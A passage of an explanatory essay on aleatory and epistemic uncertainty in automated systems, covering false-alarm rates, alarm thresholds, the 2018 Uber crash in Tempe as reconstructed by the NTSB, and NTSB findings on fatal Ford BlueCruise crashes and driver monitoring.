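Too much advice was worse than none, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. Advice for a single step helped little because it never showed the learner a complete manoeuvre. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers trained each version only three times, and results typically varied by 3 to 9 percentage points across runs.

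Both estimates triggered the same response, so the study does not show that separating them helped. They may still warrant different responses. When a building hides an approaching car, the expert can drive well because it has the car's position. The learner can copy the expert's caution, but more training will not let it detect the hidden car.

Abouelazm and colleagues also tried the aleatory estimate as a safeguard after training. The car slowed to a stop whenever the estimate was higher than in 90 percent of earlier test situations. In fairly dense traffic, the best version's success rate rose from 73.5 to 76 percent. They write that the safeguard beat all earlier versions, but with their other epistemic formula, the success rate was 71 percent with the safeguard and 72.6 percent at the formula's best setting without it.

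### False alarms and delay

An alarm that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose a pump's alarm detects 90 percent of faulty readings and goes off for 5 percent of good ones, and one reading in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 10,000 readings, it catches 9 of the 10 faulty ones and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. At 288 readings a day, the wearer gets about 14 false alarms.

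Thresholds that work on stored data may fail in operation. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for the robot arm's second alarm from stored data, and the alarm went off in more than 98 percent of steps during normal operation. Each movement affects the next observation, so errors were five to ten times as large in the running system as in the stored data. When they set the threshold from a short normal run of 300 steps instead, false alarms fell below 1 percent.

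Designers can also reduce false alarms by having the pump respond only after two alarms in a row. If the pump's false alarms are independent, their number falls from 14 a day to less than one. If errors in neighbouring readings are similar, so that each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, seven a day remain. Either way, waiting for the second alarm delays the pump's response to real faults by five minutes.

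At 45 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second), a car that waits one second for an alarm to be confirmed and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 49 metres to stop. If it slows gently during that second, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 42. Slowing gently does little harm when the alarm is false, so the car can start before anyone knows the cause and save emergency braking for confirmed alarms.

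### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gives the circumstances in the summary page for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB report reconstructs what the software did in the last 5.6 seconds:

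| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changing between vehicle and unknown object | Changing between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
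| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the single position that remained, so it repeatedly predicted that the woman was standing still. When it briefly kept a vehicle or bicycle label, it predicted that she would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

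The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could use its maximum permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision. Braking would not have prevented it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

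A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the discarded positions mattered more than the one-second delay. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, so braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed only to about 35 miles per hour. The car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds, so a correct prediction at either moment would have left room to stop.

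The NTSB did not analyse the crash in terms of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, so this is an interpretation. The one-second delay is useful when an alarm may be due to noise, because a false detection often disappears in the next readings. The main problem in Tempe was epistemic, because the software's model left out people who cross in the middle of a block, and waiting could not correct that omission. The changing labels were a sign that the software could not identify the object, and a suitable response would have been to keep tracking it and slow down.

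The crash is still weak evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The darkness may have made the sensor data ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty would be partly aleatory and slowing down would still have been right. A simple rule to slow down for any object with an unstable label might have been enough.

Uber's recording step had also failed, because the company knew that people crossed mid-block but had not added this hazard to its software. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians and were trained to expect them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to consider crossings away from crosswalks, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started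 braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Handing over to a person

In Tempe, the fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked how they behaved. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

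A person who has looked away needs time to take over. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. At 72 miles per hour, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two later crashes in which the human fallback failed. Both involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In the Philadelphia crash in March 2024, which killed two people, the Ford was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone when it hit a stationary car and pushed it into another.

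The Ford's sensors had been following a moving car that swerved around the stationary ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system recorded "no vehicle" ahead, although the distance to the stationary car fell from about 50 to 19 metres in that time. It detected that car 0.4 seconds before impact with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. A lower threshold would have made little difference by then, because 0.4 seconds of hard braking reduces speed by only about 8 miles per hour. The NTSB judged that such a crash, at night and at highway speed, was probably beyond the capabilities of the car's collision avoidance system.

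The car also had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. For the last five seconds, it rated her attentive with high confidence because her eyes pointed forwards. An image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB listed alcohol impairment and probable distraction by the phone as causes of the crash, and her speed and Ford's failure to limit it as contributing factors. The NTSB does not distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but the distinction applies here. There was little aleatory uncertainty in the camera's measurement of where she was looking. The epistemic uncertainty came from the model's assumption that looking forwards meant paying attention, and the reported confidence did not account for it.

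In the other crash, in San Antonio, the driver mostly looked at the car's central screen and glanced at the road. During the last five seconds before the crash, he watched the road for about one second in total. Each glance could reset the timer for the distraction warning. Like Uber's tracking software, Ford's timer discarded a history that would have revealed the danger. The NTSB wants such systems to evaluate glances over a longer period.

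Handovers work better when there is more time. Bagchi and colleagues describe a network of more than 1,100 cameras in California whose software looks for smoke and alerts the authorities. In August 2024 it reported a fire nine minutes before the first call from the public, and crews kept the fire to 54 acres. A car that gives its driver less than a second to take over can't rely on the driver, so it needs a fallback of its own. Similarly, Bagchi and colleagues say that cars receiving data from roadside sensors still need their own perception for when the wireless connection is slow or fails.

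The investigators in Philadelphia also had too little data to determine when the car ahead had changed lanes or how long the Ford's driver could have seen the stationary cars. The BlueCruise unit had stored only two seconds of data from before the crash. The NTSB has called for requirements to record crash data and for driver monitoring that detects distraction better.
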